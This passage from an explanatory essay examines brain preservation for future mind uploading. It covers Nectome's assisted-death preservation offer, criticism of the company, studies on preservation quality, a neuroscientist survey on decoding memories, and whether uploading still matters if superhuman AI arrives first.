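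Results in humans have been much worse. The best-preserved human brain Song has seen came from a 46-year-old man with ALS. She began preserving it about 90 minutes after his death. Hayworth did not think anyone could trace its wiring, and the chemicals never reached some regions. Song says the same of every other human brain she preserved after an appreciable delay.

The delay was longer in a case at a German hospital. *Organ donation and brain preservation after assisted dying* (German, Grotemeyer and colleagues, 2026) describes a woman in her early fifties with ALS who asked for her brain to be preserved after her assisted suicide. She died at home, and police and prosecutors had to release her body before the hospital could examine it. Doctors removed the brain 20 hours after her death and soaked it in fixative for two weeks. A tiny sample still showed synapses, but it was also full of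 small holes. The hospital had told her that reading out memories or restoring brain function was speculation about the distant future.

In *Less Dead*, Song (2026) offers to sell preservation to the public in advance, and one prospective buyer gave the price as $100,000. Clients must be terminally ill, travel to a centre in Oregon and die there with medical assistance, so that the team can start preservation in time. They can specify how they are willing to be revived, for example by refusing destructive uploading or accepting it only after 1,000 other people have done it and liked the result. Song hoped to begin preserving people in 2026.

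### The case against relying on preservation

Nectome has been controversial since it first took deposits. In 2018 MIT Technology Review's *A startup is pitching a mind-uploading service that is 100 percent fatal* quoted Nectome's founder as saying "Product-market fit is people believing that it works." Belief is a poor measure of quality here, because the customer can never report that the product failed. Fortune's *MIT ends contract with Nectome, the 100% fatal brain freeze startup* (2018) reported that MIT's Media Lab ended its contract with the company after the MIT Technology Review article appeared.

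No one can judge how well a brain has been preserved by looking at it whole. In *Perfusion quality does not necessarily predict ultrastructural preservation after hyperosmotic brain perfusion*, Slaughter, Garrood and colleagues (2026) examined three human brains and a dog's after pumping in fixative mixed with chemicals that remove water. The brains looked well preserved to the eye and on medical scans, but an electron microscope showed that the branches of the neurons had shrunk and their membranes were distorted. A preservation company therefore needs to check samples from many parts of every brain it stores.

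Soaking a fixed brain in cryoprotectant is simpler than pumping the chemicals through it, but Garrood and colleagues found that the chemicals take about nine months to spread through a whole human brain. In their first test, on samples of dog brain, they didn't wait long enough and ice damaged the tissue. A slower version worked well. But soaking cannot repair damage that occurred before the fixative arrived, and the three human brains they used had gone without fixative for about two to five days.

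The need for assisted dying creates another problem. German and colleagues worry that patients who want to donate organs might choose to die sooner than they otherwise would. Patients who believe preservation could save their own lives would have an even stronger reason to do so. A person with dementia might want to die before the disease destroys more memories, perhaps while life is still worth living.

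Someone also has to look after the preserved brain until uploading works. If a storage company had a 1 percent chance of failing each year, a brain would have a 90 percent chance of lasting ten years but only a 37 percent chance of lasting a century. If AI arrived first, it could therefore help the people in storage by bringing emulation forward from the neuroscientists' median date of 2125, though someone would still have to want to revive them.

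### Whether a preserved brain keeps its memories

Preserving a brain is pointless if memories depend on activity that stops at death, but several kinds of evidence suggest that long-term memories don't. Surgeons sometimes cool patients until the brain's electrical activity stops. According to *Structural brain preservation*, this has no major effect on their long-term memory or personality, and some avalanche survivors have recovered after similar interruptions. In an experiment described in *Extending biostasis to pregnancy*, worms that had learned a behaviour still showed it after researchers froze and revived them. No one has independently repeated that experiment, and a worm has only about 300 neurons.

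These cases show that memories can outlast a pause in activity, at least in brains that start working again. They don't show that anyone could read the memories from a brain that will never restart. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues asked neuroscientists about this in the survey that also produced the 2125 date. They told respondents to assume that aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation had worked perfectly. The median answers were:

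| Question | Median probability |
|---|---|
| Could someone in theory decode at least some long-term memories from the preserved brain? | 41% |
| Could someone in theory make an emulation that reproduces the original's long-term memory, using recordings only from other members of the species? | 40% |
| Could they do it with recordings from the same individual, made before death? | 62% |

The median answers to the first two questions are surprisingly close. Decoding a single memory should be much easier than reproducing them all, so respondents may have been answering a more general question about whether brain structure stores memories. Answers to the first question clustered around 75 percent and around 10 percent, so relatively few people held a view near the median of 41 percent.

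Most respondents (70.5 percent) agreed that long-term memories lie mainly in the connections between neurons and the strengths of synapses. But a majority also thought that reading out a memory would require knowing the types and locations of at least some individual molecules. Aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation probably keeps most of these molecules in place, though an electron microscope would miss them. Memory specialists were less hopeful about decoding than the other respondents (30 percent against 50), but the difference could easily be due to chance.

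Two of the survey's three authors work for organisations involved in preservation, which is a reason for some caution. But the results suggest that informed people are deeply divided, even when they assume a quality of preservation that no one has shown in a human. That doesn't support the claim in *Less Dead* that preservation keeps all the information needed for revival. The 62 percent answer is also little help to anyone dying now, because no one can record more than a tiny fraction of a human brain's neurons.

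### Which hopes survive if AI comes first

If superhuman AI comes first, uploading will arrive too late to prevent it from overtaking us. Hanson's economy of ems is also very unlikely in that case, since AI would do the work that was supposed to pay for the ems.

Surviving as an upload depends much less on whether emulation or AI comes first. It requires that the transition leave people alive and free to choose, that brain structure hold what matters about a person, and that a copy count as survival. AI arriving first doesn't rule out any of these. If the transition goes well, that order could even be better for people now in middle age, who would probably die before human researchers developed uploading on their own. People dying now have much worse odds, because they also need better preservation than anyone has yet demonstrated in a human brain.

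Part of the wider hope for humanity could survive too. Uploads and generic emulations might carry human ways of thinking into a world run by AI, but they would probably be a small minority who depended on others for support. Moravec wanted people to share fully in the machines' future. If uploading came after superhuman AI, people might be able to do that only with the consent of the machines or their owners.
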